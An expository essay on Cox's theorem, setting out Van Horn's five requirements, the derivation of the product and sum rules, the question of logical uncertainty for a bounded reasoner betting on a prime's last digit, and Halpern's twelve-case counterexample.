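# Cox's theorem and the reasoner that cannot compute logical consequences

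## The question, and the terms it needs

Cox's theorem is a result in the foundations of probability theory about plausibilities, which are numbers for how credible a proposition is on given information. It shows that any system of plausibilities that meets a short list of requirements can be rescaled to ordinary probability. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003), a guide to the theorem, describes the requirements as qualitative and intended to secure consistency with deductive logic and agreement with common sense. Consistency with logic is hard to satisfy because a person or a machine can accept a set of axioms without knowing everything that follows from them.

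Manfred (2014) illustrates the difficulty in *Foundations of Probability*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, by imagining a robot that is offered a bet on the last digit of the 3^^^3-th prime. The notation stands for repeated exponentiation: 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. No computer could reach that prime before the sun died. But the robot knows that a prime above 5 cannot end in an even digit or in 5, which leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9. It has no reason to prefer one of the four, so a probability of 1/4 for each seems sensible. The robot would then pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

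Suppose also that the robot is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, the basic statements from which proofs about numbers start. These axioms already determine the digit. The forum post *Logical uncertainty kind of a proposal at least* gives a smaller version of the bet, in which the robot has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime. That digit is 3, so a robot that spreads its odds evenly over 1, 3, 7 and 9 puts three quarters of them on statements that arithmetic refutes. Manfred concluded that giving any probability to a wrong digit amounts to giving probability to 0 = 1, though one reader disputed this step in the comments.

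Let X stand for all the robot's information, including the axioms, and D for the true statement about the digit, whichever of the four it is. Do Cox's requirements force D to have probability 1 given X before anyone has found a proof of D? If they do, odds of 1/4 violate the requirements, and the theorem gives no reason to treat such odds as probabilities. If they do not, the theorem may cover ignorance of arithmetic just as it covers ignorance of the weather.

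Richard Cox, a professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, stated axioms for probable inference and derived the rules of probability from them in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946), an article in the *American Journal of Physics*. He developed the argument into a book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). His first aim there was to find principles that hold however one measures probability, as Carnot's principle holds on every scale of temperature. Many statisticians of the period applied probability only to the long-run frequencies of repeatable events. Cox's derivation did not use frequencies, so it gave a reason to apply the same rules to a single uncertain statement.

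The physicist E. T. Jaynes built a general theory of inference on this result. In the preface to *Probability Theory*, a manuscript published as a book after his death, Jaynes (1995) traced the work to lectures he gave at Stanford in 1956. There he combined Cox's theorems with the qualitative patterns of plausible reasoning that the mathematician George Pólya had found in how mathematicians guess at results before proving them. Jaynes concluded that the rules of probability are "uniquely valid principles of logic in general", and he called the subject extended logic.

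### Propositions and connectives

A proposition is an unambiguous statement that is either true or false, even if nobody can find out which. In *Probability Theory* (2003), Jaynes accepts "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" as a proposition, although the evidence that would settle it is probably gone. He rejects a comparison of the sustained quality of their music, which is too vague to be true or false. "The 3^^^3-th prime ends in 7" is also a proposition by this definition.

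The connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies" build compound propositions out of simpler ones. A proposition that the logic in use does not break into smaller propositions is atomic. A truth table lists every way of assigning true (T) and false (F) to the atomic propositions and gives the value of the compound in each case:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | A implies B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
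| T | T | F | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | F | T | F |
| F | T | T | F | T | T |
| F | F | T | F | F | T |

The last column differs from ordinary speech. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so a false proposition implies every proposition. Jaynes calls this a tricky point and gives the example "Beethoven outlived Berlioz". The statement is false, so in the truth-table sense it implies every proposition, yet it is not self-contradictory and nobody could deduce all of history from it.

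A tautology is a compound proposition that is true in every row of its truth table, such as "Beethoven met Berlioz or he did not". Two propositions are equivalent in this sense when their columns match. Van Horn notes that whether they match is decidable, meaning that a mechanical check always ends with an answer. But five atomic propositions need 32 rows and a hundred need more than 10^30, so a reasoner may run out of time before recognising a tautology.

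Boolean algebra is the system of rules for calculating with propositions, as ordinary algebra is for numbers. An equals sign between two propositions means that they have the same truth value. Some of its laws resemble those of ordinary algebra, such as the law that "A and B" equals "B and A". Others have no counterpart among numbers. For example, "A and A" equals A, whereas a number multiplied by itself is usually a different number. Cox illustrates another law, that "(A or B) and B" equals B, with an everyday example. Calling a man a fool or a knave, and then adding that he is a knave, amounts to just calling him a knave.

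This equation is obvious once someone points it out, but many are not. According to Jaynes, two propositions may plainly say the same thing, or it may take "immense mathematical labor" to prove that each is true exactly when the other is. He adds that the difference does not matter for logic "once it is established" that they are equivalent. He then states, as the most primitive axiom of plausible reasoning, that propositions with the same truth value are equally plausible. The axiom does not repeat the condition that the equivalence be established. Whether it requires a reasoner to treat two propositions as equally plausible before proving them equivalent depends on whether that condition is implied.

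### Entailment, proof and the choice of logic

Truth tables belong to propositional logic, which ignores the internal structure of atomic propositions and so misses much of ordinary mathematical reasoning. For example, every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and 101 is a prime above 5, so 101 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Propositional logic represents these three statements by three unrelated letters, so the truth table has a row in which the first two are true and the third is false. First-order logic represents the structure within the statements, using names for objects, symbols for properties and relations, and the phrases "for all" and "there is", and this makes the argument about 101 valid.

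One proposition entails another when the second is true in every logically possible case where the first is true. In propositional logic, the cases are the rows of a truth table. In first-order logic, they are models, which are mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axiom system for the whole numbers, includes axioms such as "n + 0 = n" and "no two numbers have the same successor". Together, its axioms entail that 2 + 2 = 4, because the equation holds in every structure that satisfies them all.

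A statement is provable if it has a proof, which is a finite list of statements where each is an axiom or is derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule for manipulating symbols. One such rule, modus ponens, permits the step from A and "A implies B" to B. Entailment and provability have different definitions, but Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that they coincide in first-order logic, so whatever the axioms entail has a proof. The theorem gives no bound on the length of that proof or the time needed to find it.

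*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, cites Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem for the fact that any sufficiently rich logical system leaves some sentences undecided, neither provable nor refutable. D, which concerns the last digit of a particular prime, is not one of these sentences. A machine could in principle list the primes in order and stop at the right one, and each step of that calculation corresponds to steps in a proof. The axioms therefore entail D, and D is provable, but the robot has no proof of it.

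"Agreement with logic" means different things in propositional and first-order logic. Van Horn states his requirements for the propositional calculus, where "the 3^^^3-th prime ends in 7" can be an atomic proposition, true in some rows of a truth table and false in others. Manfred had first-order logic in mind, where the axioms of arithmetic allow only one of the four possible last digits (1, 3, 7 and 9).

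### Probability on given information

Every plausibility in Cox's approach is relative to what Van Horn calls a state of information, written X. It summarises all that a reasoner has to go on about some set of atomic propositions, including soft information that makes nothing certain. P(A | X) is the probability of A given X, and P(A | B, X) is the probability of A once the reasoner adds to X the information that B is true. For example, the probability of rolling a six with a fair die is 1/6. Someone who learns only that the number is even should raise this to a conditional probability of 1/3, because six is one of the three even numbers.

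Two rules govern these numbers. The product rule is P(A and B | X) = P(A | B, X) P(B | X). If A is "six" and B is "even", it gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which is also the probability of a six, because every six is even. The sum rule is P(A | X) + P(not A | X) = 1, so the probability of not rolling a six is 5/6. Cox's theorem derives both rules, up to a change of scale, from requirements stated without reference to probability.

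A separate tradition defends the same rules through betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at an agent's own odds, that together lose money in every possible case. In Manfred's example, an agent thinks each side of a coin has a 55% chance of landing up. It will pay a dollar for two tickets, one returning 98 cents on heads and the other 98 cents on tails, and so it loses two cents however the coin falls. For the prime, it is unclear what counts as a possible case. If the digit is 3, a ticket on 7 loses in every arithmetically possible case, but the robot cannot tell this ticket from a winning one.

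The word "coherent" has the same ambiguity, since it describes probabilities that satisfy the rules relative to a stated logic. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) defines coherence by three conditions: a trivially true statement has probability 1, equivalent statements have equal probability, and P(A) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). If truth tables decide which statements are equivalent, the second condition applies only to statements with the same truth-table column. If provability from the axioms decides it, every theorem of arithmetic is equivalent to a trivially true statement and must have probability 1, however hard it is to prove. Yuan concludes that coherence in this stronger sense cannot represent uncertainty about the digits of π.

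### Empirical and logical uncertainty

When a die lies under a cup, which face is up is an empirical question. Everything the observer knows is compatible with all six results, and the observer can narrow them down by lifting the cup but not by thinking further. In Yuan's example, the 10^100-th digit of π, most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random and mathematicians have not proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run. The definition of π is compatible with only one value, so finding the digit requires a calculation rather than an observation of the outside world.

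This second sort of uncertainty, about what follows from what one already accepts, is called logical uncertainty. It can vary by fine degrees. Yuan points out that before any divisibility tests, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number near 10^100, this is about 1 in 230. If the reasoner divides the number by 2 and finds a remainder, the probability doubles to about 1 in 115, even though the number's digits already determined that it was odd.

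An agent can have either sort of uncertainty without any of the other. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of its universe, and so has no empirical uncertainty, but can work out their consequences only roughly. They also describe the reverse, a video-game player called Alexei who can hold entire games in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would produce.

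Alexei comes close to logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one is certain of. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as central to classical Bayesian rationality, the theory that a rational agent holds probabilities and revises them by conditioning on evidence. A bounded reasoner has limited time and memory and has drawn only some of the consequences of its beliefs. Every human is a bounded reasoner, and so is the robot with ten seconds to name a digit. Someone who has carried the deductions further can offer a bounded reasoner bets that look fair to it but are certain to lose.

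Cox considered mathematics when he set out his axioms. He took from the nineteenth-century logician John Venn a list of inferences whose results people hold with less than full confidence, including long and complicated deductions. Cox compared these deductions to a run of luck at dice, which any one throw can end. Similarly, the more sums a bank statement contains, the less likely its final balance is to be correct, since one error makes the total wrong. But his example concerns errors in a calculation that someone has already done, which depend partly on empirical facts about that person, whereas the robot has not yet done its calculation. Jaynes says in a footnote to his preface that probability theory is for problems with incomplete information and is not needed where deductive reasoning can solve the problem. Deductive reasoning can solve the problem of the prime, but only in more steps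 than the robot will ever be able to take.

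## What Cox's theorem assumes and how it derives the rules of probability

Cox built his 1961 book on two axioms. The first is that the probability of a proposition given some evidence determines the probability of its negation given the same evidence. The second is that the probability that two propositions are both true depends only on the probability of one given the evidence and the probability of the other given the evidence and the first. Cox derived the rules of probability from these axioms using Boolean algebra, but he also assumed that certain functions were differentiable. Jaynes began from three informal requirements, which *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) lists as representation by real numbers, qualitative agreement with common sense, and consistency with true-false logic.

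Van Horn set out to state exactly what the proof assumes. His version has five requirements, labeled R1 to R5, and does not assume differentiability. The notation (A | X) means the plausibility of A given the state of information X. It has no P because we have not yet shown that plausibilities behave like probabilities.

### The five requirements

Under R1, every plausibility (A | X) is a single real number no greater than T, the plausibility of a proposition known to be true. At this stage the numbers only rank propositions, with higher numbers for more plausible ones. A scale that puts certainty at infinity can meet R1 if it is rescaled with the arctangent function, which maps the whole number line into a finite interval and keeps the order.

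The number measures how credible a proposition is, not how true it is. Someone who sees Jim sitting at a table may be fairly confident that he is over six feet tall, but the proposition is either true or false. A vague statement such as "Jim is tall" can be somewhat true. Van Horn excludes such statements but lets a reasoner replace them with definite ones such as "Mary said that Jim is tall".

R2 makes plausibilities compatible with the propositional calculus, the logic of truth tables. It has four clauses:

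- R2.1: if A is equivalent to A′, then (A | X) = (A′ | X).
- R2.2: if A is a tautology, then (A | X) = T.
- R2.3: (A | B, C, X) = (A | (B and C), X).
- R2.4: if X is consistent and (not A | X) < T, then the state of information A, X is also consistent.

R2.1 lets a reasoner exchange equivalent propositions. "Equivalent" here means having the same truth table, so the clause does not by itself cover two atomic statements that only a proof in arithmetic shows to be equivalent. Under R2.3, learning B and then C is the same as learning "B and C". In R2.4, a state of information is consistent if it does not give the value T to both a proposition and its negation. The clause means that if the information leaves any possibility that A is true, adding A to it cannot create a contradiction.

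R3 concerns negation. There is a nonincreasing function S₀ such that (not A | X) = S₀(A | X) for every A and every consistent X. New evidence that makes rain more plausible therefore cannot also make the absence of rain more plausible. R3 also fixes the bottom of the scale at L = S₀(T), the plausibility of a proposition known to be false. Since A is equivalent to "not not A", (A | X) = S₀(not A | X). The plausibility (not A | X) is no greater than T, and S₀ is nonincreasing, so (A | X) cannot be less than L.

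Van Horn regards R1 and R3 as connected, because if the plausibilities of A and "not A" could vary independently, a reasoner would need two numbers to describe its uncertainty about A. Some rival theories use two numbers. In the belief-function theory of the statistician Glenn Shafer, a person's degree of belief in A does not determine how far that person doubts A, so someone with no evidence can have a low degree of belief in both A and its negation. Finally, Van Horn argues on practical grounds that a single number is the simplest option and works with the usual principle of choosing the action with the greatest expected utility.

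R4 ensures that the scale has no gaps. There must be a nonempty set P₀ of plausibility values that is dense between L and T, which means that any two numbers in that range, however close, have a member of P₀ between them. Moreover, for any three values y₁, y₂ and y₃ in P₀, some consistent state of information X must contain atomic propositions A₁, A₂ and A₃ such that

(A₁ | X) = y₁, (A₂ | A₁, X) = y₂ and (A₃ | A₂, A₁, X) = y₃.

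The set P₀ need not contain every number in the range, so a system that used only fractions could satisfy R4. The reason for R4 is that a general logic of plausible reasoning should work for any subject, so it should at least handle three unrelated propositions of arbitrary plausibility. Even one proposition can take a continuum of values in different states of information. For example, the plausibility that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour depends on the isotope's half-life, which could be any value in a continuous range before someone measures it. Terenin and Draper object that R4 excludes a problem as ordinary as rolling two dice.

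R5 concerns conjunction. There is a function F such that, for all A and B and every consistent X,

(A and B | X) = F((A | B, X), (B | X)).

F is continuous, and it is strictly increasing in each argument when both arguments are above L. Continuity means that a tiny change in the plausibility of B cannot make the plausibility of "A and B" jump. Strict increase means that if B becomes more plausible and the plausibility of A given B stays the same, "A and B" must become more plausible too. Some critics think this requirement is too strong. The exception at L is needed because if B is impossible, "A and B" is impossible however plausible A is given B.

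### Why conjunction depends on two plausibilities

The plausibility of "A and B" might depend on four others: (A | X), (B | X), (A | B, X) and (B | A, X). Dupré and Tipler observe in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value* that justifying the choice made in R5 requires examining many special cases. Van Horn works through them, following the approach of an earlier book by Myron Tribus. The four plausibilities form 15 nonempty combinations. But "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", so combinations that differ only by swapping A and B count as one, which leaves nine candidates.

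Three of the candidates fail when A is a tautology. "A and B" is then equivalent to B, while (A | X) and (A | B, X) both equal T, so a function of either or both would give every B the same plausibility. A fourth candidate, which uses (A | B, X) and (B | A, X), fails when A and B are the same atomic proposition. Both numbers are then T, but "A and A" is equivalent to A, which can have any plausibility.

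The fifth candidate, which uses (A | X) and (B | X), fails because these two plausibilities do not determine the plausibility of "A and B". Suppose that A is "the coin lands heads", and that A and its negation are equally plausible. If B is "the coin does not land heads", then "A and B" is impossible. If B is also "the coin lands heads", then "A and B" is as plausible as heads. The two plausibilities are the same in both cases, so no function of them can give both answers. Van Horn adds that such a function would make some pairs of propositions impossible together even when they were unrelated and each was possible alone.

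The other four candidates all include (B | X) and (A | B, X), up to an exchange of A and B. One uses only these two, and the others add (A | X), (B | A, X) or both. Jaynes gave an intuitive reason for using only those two. "A and B" can be true only if B is true, so (B | X) matters. If B is true, A must also be true for "A and B" to be true, so (A | B, X) matters. If B is false, "A and B" is false however plausible A is, so (A | X) adds nothing.

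Tribus claimed to eliminate the three larger candidates. He argued that two of them unavoidably involve plausibilities given inconsistent information, which have no clear value. Van Horn was unconvinced, since one can pick a value for such cases. He concedes that there is "no completely compelling reason" to choose any one of the four, but he prefers the pair in R5, on which the rest of the proof depends, because it is the simplest and many people find it intuitive.

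### From regrouping to the product rule

The first step is to calculate the plausibility of "A and B and C" in two ways. Let x = (A | B, C, X), y = (B | C, X) and z = (C | X). If the reasoner groups B with C, R5 gives

(A and (B and C) | X) = F((A | (B and C), X), (B and C | X)).

By R2.3 the first argument is x, and by R5 again the second is F(y, z), so the result is F(x, F(y, z)). If the reasoner groups A with B instead, R5 gives

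((A and B) and C | X) = F((A and B | C, X), (C | X)) = F(F(x, y), z).

The two groupings have the same truth table, so R2.1 makes their plausibilities equal:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This is the associativity equation, which ordinary addition and multiplication also satisfy. R4 guarantees that every triple of values in P₀ occurs in some state of information, so the equation holds for all such triples. Since P₀ is dense and F is continuous, the equation holds for every x, y and z between L and T.

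A theorem by the mathematician János Aczél identifies the functions that satisfy this equation. If F is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g such that

g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y).

F is therefore addition after g rescales the plausibilities. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) also gives the converse, that any strictly increasing function built from addition in this way is associative. When F is multiplication, g is the logarithm, which turns products into sums. On a percentage scale, where F(x, y) = xy/100, two plausibilities of 50 combine to give 25, and the function that turns this combination into a sum is g(x) = ln(x/100).

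A sketch of one argument shows why such weak assumptions are enough. One can pick a plausibility c between L and T and set g(c) = −1. Combining c with itself gives F(c, c), and g(F(c, c)) must be −2. Combining three copies of c gives a plausibility with the value −3, however the copies are grouped, because F is associative. Because F is continuous, there is a plausibility d such that F(d, d) = c, and g(d) must be −1/2. Continuing in this way matches every negative fraction with a plausibility. These plausibilities are in the right order because F is strictly increasing, and continuity gives the values in between.

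Addition gives the same result in either order, so F(x, y) = F(y, x), although none of the requirements mentions this symmetry. *Aczélian n-ary semigroups* (2011) extends the theorem to functions of more than two arguments. It has to assume symmetry for those functions but notes that Aczél did not need it for two arguments. It also credits Craigen and Páles with a shorter proof of his result. The requirement that F be strictly increasing cannot be dropped. Dupré and Tipler explain that it rules out F(x, x) = x except at the two ends of the scale. Without it there are infinitely many other continuous associative functions, including the one that returns the smaller of its two arguments.

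Cox reached multiplication by calculus. He differentiated the associativity equation and studied G(u, v), the rate at which F changes with its second argument divided by the rate at which it changes with its first. The equation implies that the product G(x, y)G(y, z) does not depend on y, so G must have the form aH(u)/H(v), where a is a constant and H is some function of one variable. Integrating this leads to

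C P(F(y, z)) = P(y) P(z)^a,

where C is another constant and P is a function obtained from H. Substituting the result into the associativity equation forces a to be 1. Cox's argument is short, but it assumes that F is smooth, whereas Aczél's theorem needs only continuity.

To get from addition to multiplication in Van Horn's version, define w(x) as e raised to the power g(x). Exponentials turn sums into products, so w(F(x, y)) = w(x) w(y). Writing w(A | X) for the result of applying w to the number (A | X), R5 becomes

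w(A and B | X) = w(A | B, X) w(B | X).

This is the product rule. Van Horn calls the rescaled numbers proto-probabilities, because they do not yet obey the sum rule.

The product rule also determines the ends of the new scale. Let D be a tautology and A any proposition that is not known to be false. "D and A" is equivalent to A, and D remains certain after the reasoner learns A, so

w(A | X) = w(D and A | X) = w(D | A, X) w(A | X) = w(T) w(A | X).

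Dividing by w(A | X), which is positive, gives w(T) = 1. Certainty therefore has the value 1.

To find the value for impossibility, suppose that w(L) were positive, say 0.01. R4 would then provide two propositions A₁ and A₂ such that w(A₁ | X) and w(A₂ | A₁, X) were the same number between 0.01 and its square root, 0.1. If both were about 0.05, "A₁ and A₂" would have a proto-probability of about 0.0025, below the supposed minimum. The same contradiction arises for any positive value, so w(L) = 0.

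### From negation to the sum rule

R3 requires only that S₀ never increase, but double negation makes it strictly decreasing. Because A is equivalent to "not not A", applying S₀ twice returns the original plausibility, so S₀(S₀(x)) = x, and S₀ cannot map two different plausibilities to the same value. S₀ also cannot jump, because a jump would leave a gap in its values, which R4 makes dense. Van Horn can therefore extend S₀ to a continuous, strictly decreasing function on the whole range from L to T.

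A function of this kind has exactly one fixed point, a value a for which S₀(a) = a. A proposition with this plausibility is exactly as plausible as its negation, like "heads" for a fair coin. Its proto-probability w(a) can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, but on the probability scale it has to be 1/2. Van Horn therefore defines

p(x) = w(x)^r, where r = −ln 2 / ln w(a).

This makes p(a) = 1/2. Since w(a) lies between 0 and 1, its logarithm is negative, so r is positive and p, like w, is strictly increasing. The values 0 and 1 don't change, and the product rule still holds because the power of a product is the product of the powers.

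Let S be the negation function on the new scale, so that p(not A | X) = S(p(A | X)). S is continuous, strictly decreasing and its own inverse, and it sends 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 1/2 to itself. The straight line S(x) = 1 − x has all these properties, but so do many curves. The proof excludes the curves by calculating the probability of "not A and B" in two ways, using the connection between negation and conjunction.

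Let y = p(B | X) and x = p(A and B | X), so that p(A | B, X) = x/y by the product rule. The direct calculation is

p(not A and B | X) = p(not A | B, X) p(B | X) = y S(x/y).

The indirect calculation uses two auxiliary propositions, C = "not A or not B" and D = "A or not B". By De Morgan's laws, the negation of an "and" is an "or" of negations, so C is equivalent to "not (A and B)" and p(C | X) = S(x). "D and C" is equivalent to "not B", because both hold if B is false, and they contradict each other if B is true, since D then requires A and C requires "not A". Thus p(D and C | X) = S(y), and the product rule gives p(D | C, X) = S(y)/S(x).

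Now negate D. The probability of "not D" given C and X is S(S(y)/S(x)), and multiplying by p(C | X) gives

p(not D and C | X) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

By De Morgan's laws and double negation, "not D" is equivalent to "not A and B". Whenever that is true, C is true as well, so "not D and C" is also equivalent to "not A and B". The two calculations therefore concern the same proposition, and equating them gives

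y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

Negating D given C requires the state of information C, X to be consistent. R2.4 guarantees this because p(not C | X) = x < 1. R4 and continuity then extend the equation to all x and y with 0 < x ≤ y < 1.

If S(x) = 1 − x, both sides of the equation equal y − x. Van Horn relies on a 1994 book by the mathematician J. B. Paris for the proof that no other function with the listed properties satisfies it. Cox had solved a similar equation by assuming differentiability, and found a family of solutions, x^k + S(x)^k = 1, with k arbitrary. He set k to 1 as a convention. In Van Horn's version the choice of r has already done this, because S(1/2) = 1/2 holds only if 2 × (1/2)^k = 1, and so only if k = 1. The result is the sum rule:

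p(A | X) + p(not A | X) = 1.

The function p turns plausibilities into numbers between 0 and 1 that obey both rules, and these are the probabilities written P(A | X) in the first section. Because p is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the plausibilities and can be inverted to recover them. If no rescaling turns a system of plausible reasoning into probability theory, the system must violate at least one of R1 to R5. Van Horn also checks that the requirements are consistent, because ordinary probability theory satisfies them all when the states of information are probability distributions.

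The rules for other compound propositions follow from these two. Splitting A according to whether B is true gives

p(A and B | X) + p(A and not B | X) = p(A | X) [p(B | A, X) + p(not B | A, X)] = p(A | X).

"A or B" is equivalent to "not (not A and not B)", so its probability is 1 − p(not A and not B | X). Using the splitting rule twice, Cox obtains

p(A or B | X) = p(A | X) + p(B | X) − p(A and B | X).

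If A and B cannot both be true, the last term is zero and the two probabilities simply add.

### The equivalences that the proof uses

R2.1 applies to every pair of propositions with matching truth tables, however long they are. The derivation of the two rules applies it only to a few short equivalences, including those used in choosing the arguments of F:

| Equivalence | Use in the argument |
|---|---|
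| "A and B" = "B and A" | Reduces the candidates for F from 15 to nine, and lets the product rule start from either proposition |
| "A and A" = A | Eliminates one candidate for F |
| "D and A" = A, where D is a tautology | Eliminates three candidates for F, and gives certainty the value 1 |
| "(A and B) and C" = "A and (B and C)" | Makes F associative, which leads to the product rule |
| "not not A" = A | Sets the lower limit L, and makes negation its own inverse |
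| "not (A and B)" = "not A or not B" | Gives the probability of C in the proof of the sum rule |
| "not (A or B)" = "not A and not B" | Gives the negation of D in the proof of the sum rule |
| "(A or not B) and (not A or not B)" = "not B" | Gives the probability of "D and C" |
| "(not A and B) and (not A or not B)" = "not A and B" | Shows that the two calculations concern the same proposition |

A truth table of at most eight rows is enough to check any of these, because none contains more than three letters. The letters can stand for propositions of any length, and we can check the equivalence without examining what those propositions say. For instance, "A and B" and "B and A" have the same truth value even if A is an unsettled conjecture.

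Cox made a comparable list of seventeen equations for his own proof. One is double negation. The other sixteen form eight pairs, and swapping "and" with "or" turns each equation in a pair into the other. He noted that double negation and one equation from each pair, nine in all, are enough to derive the rest.

### A worked change of scale

Suppose someone records the square of each probability. They record a proposition with probability 0.8 as 0.64, and its negation, with probability 0.2, as 0.04. These add up to 0.68 instead of 1, so the squares do not satisfy the sum rule. They still rank propositions in the right order, and Cox remarked that the square of a measure of probability is as legitimate a scale as the original.

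The records also fit Van Horn's requirements for conjunction and negation. The square of a product is the product of the squares, so F(x, y) = xy. For example, if B has probability 0.5 and A given B has probability 0.8, "A and B" has probability 0.4, and the recorded values satisfy 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, which is 0.4 squared. To find the entry for a negation, one takes the square root to recover the probability, subtracts it from 1 and squares the result:

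S₀(x) = (1 − √x)².

The proof now recovers the ordinary scale without being told that the entries are squares. Since F is already multiplication, g can be the logarithm, and w(x) = x. The fixed point of S₀ satisfies a = (1 − √a)², so √a = 1 − √a, which gives √a = 1/2 and a = 1/4. The exponent is

r = −ln 2 / ln(1/4) = ln 2 / (2 ln 2) = 1/2.

So p(x) is the square root of x. The entries 0.64 and 0.04 become 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1.

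Aczél's theorem does not determine g completely, since any positive multiple of g also turns F into addition. But the choice does not affect the final scale. For example, if g were twice the logarithm, w(x) would be x² and w(a) would be 1/16. The exponent r would then be 1/4, and p(x) would again be the square root of x.

Squared probabilities obey the product rule and satisfy the equation that connects negation with conjunction, with both sides equal to (√y − √x)². They fail the condition S(1/2) = 1/2, because a proposition that is as plausible as its negation has the value 1/4 on the squared scale instead of 1/2. This condition picks out the probability scale from all the scales that consist of powers of probabilities.

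### Which probabilities to assign

The two rules relate probabilities to one another but do not determine the initial ones. For example, the robot betting on the last digit of a huge prime has four possible answers, which we can treat as atomic propositions. If the robot is certain, given its information, that exactly one of them is true, the rules require the four probabilities to add up to 1. Probabilities of 1/4 each meet this condition, and so do 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

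Van Horn treats the assignment of prior probabilities, from which inference starts, as a separate issue. Jaynes addressed it with additional principles. One requires that the probabilities stay the same under any change to the problem that leaves the state of information the same. If the robot knows nothing that distinguishes 3 from 7, exchanging them leaves its information unchanged, so the two digits must have equal probability. Applied to all four digits, this gives 1/4 each. According to Van Horn, this method does not always lead to a single answer, because too few such changes can leave several candidates and too many can leave none. Another principle, maximum entropy, selects the most uncertain distribution that fits the available information.

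Shafer considers someone who knows nothing about whether living things orbit the star Sirius. That person might list two possibilities, life and no life, and give each a probability of 1/2. But the list could instead contain life, planets without life, and no planets, and equal shares would then give life a probability of 1/3. Shafer takes this as evidence that a single probability cannot represent ignorance. Van Horn replies that the two lists describe different states of information, since the person who makes the longer list knows that life there would need a planet. Both assignments obey the product and sum rules, so the choice between them has to rest on something other than Cox's theorem.

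## Doubts about the premises: counterexamples, repaired proofs and the choice of logic

The most technical-looking of Van Horn's five requirements, R4, is that there must be states of information in which three atomic propositions can have almost any plausibilities. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (1999) used an example with only twelve possible cases to show that the theorem fails without some such condition.

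### A counterexample with twelve cases

Halpern treats a proposition as the set of cases in which it is true. He gives each case a weight. With one exception, the plausibility of A given B is the share of B's weight that lies in A, which is an ordinary conditional probability. The cases form four groups of three:

| Group | Weights | First case, given the first two | First two cases, given all three | First case, given all three |
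|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

The weights in groups 2, 3 and 4 also carry factors of 10^4, 10^8 and 10^18, which cancel out of every fraction in the table.

The exception is group 4. Whenever the given information leaves all three of its cases possible, Halpern moves a small amount δ from the weight of the first case to that of the second, so the last entry is (3 − δ)/19 instead of 3/19. If the information rules out the third case, the first two weights stay at 3 and 2.

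R5 says that F combines the two middle fractions in each row to give the last one. The second row therefore gives F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19, and the fourth gives F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19. Together they yield

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

The first and third rows give the other grouping:

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.

The results differ, so F is not associative. Any rescaling that produced the product rule would turn F into multiplication, which is associative, so no such rescaling exists.

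The standard proof establishes the associativity equation only for three plausibilities that occur in succession, as the plausibility of C, then of B given C, then of A given B and C. In Halpern's domain, 3/5 and 5/11 occur in succession, and so do 5/11 and 11/19, but all three never do, so no conjunction in the domain requires the two ways of grouping them to give the same value.

Requiring smoothness does not rule out Halpern's counterexample. His F is infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing above zero, and the negation of a proposition with plausibility x has plausibility exactly 1 − x. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the system can be very close to a probability distribution. Halpern conjectures that every system meeting these conditions is close to a rescaled probability, though he leaves open what "close" should mean.

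### Whether density is a reasonable demand

R4 is a variation on the density condition in Paris's proof, and both exclude the example. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern accepts Paris's proof but finds the density condition unnatural. No finite domain can satisfy it, and many domains of interest in artificial intelligence are finite.

Paul Snow replied that Cox had not made the mistake. At one point in his 1946 article, Cox explicitly assumes that the associativity equation holds for all values of x, y and z. Halpern (1999), in the mailing-list post *Re: Cox's Theorem*, conceded this but maintained that it affected neither his results nor their interpretation. Snow (1999), in the post *counterexample to cox*, took the concession to mean that Halpern had no counterexample to any of Cox's theorems. He added that Cox's 1978 paper did not need the assumption, because it states the range and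 density of the plausibility values.

Snow is right about the history, but Halpern has a good answer on the substance. If F is associative everywhere and has continuous second derivatives, it is multiplication after a change of scale, whatever the plausibilities are, so assuming this assumes much of the conclusion. Cox also needs the equation linking negation with conjunction to hold for all x and y, which Halpern finds hard to regard as a natural requirement. In a finite domain, both assumptions constrain F and S even at numbers that are not the plausibility of anything.

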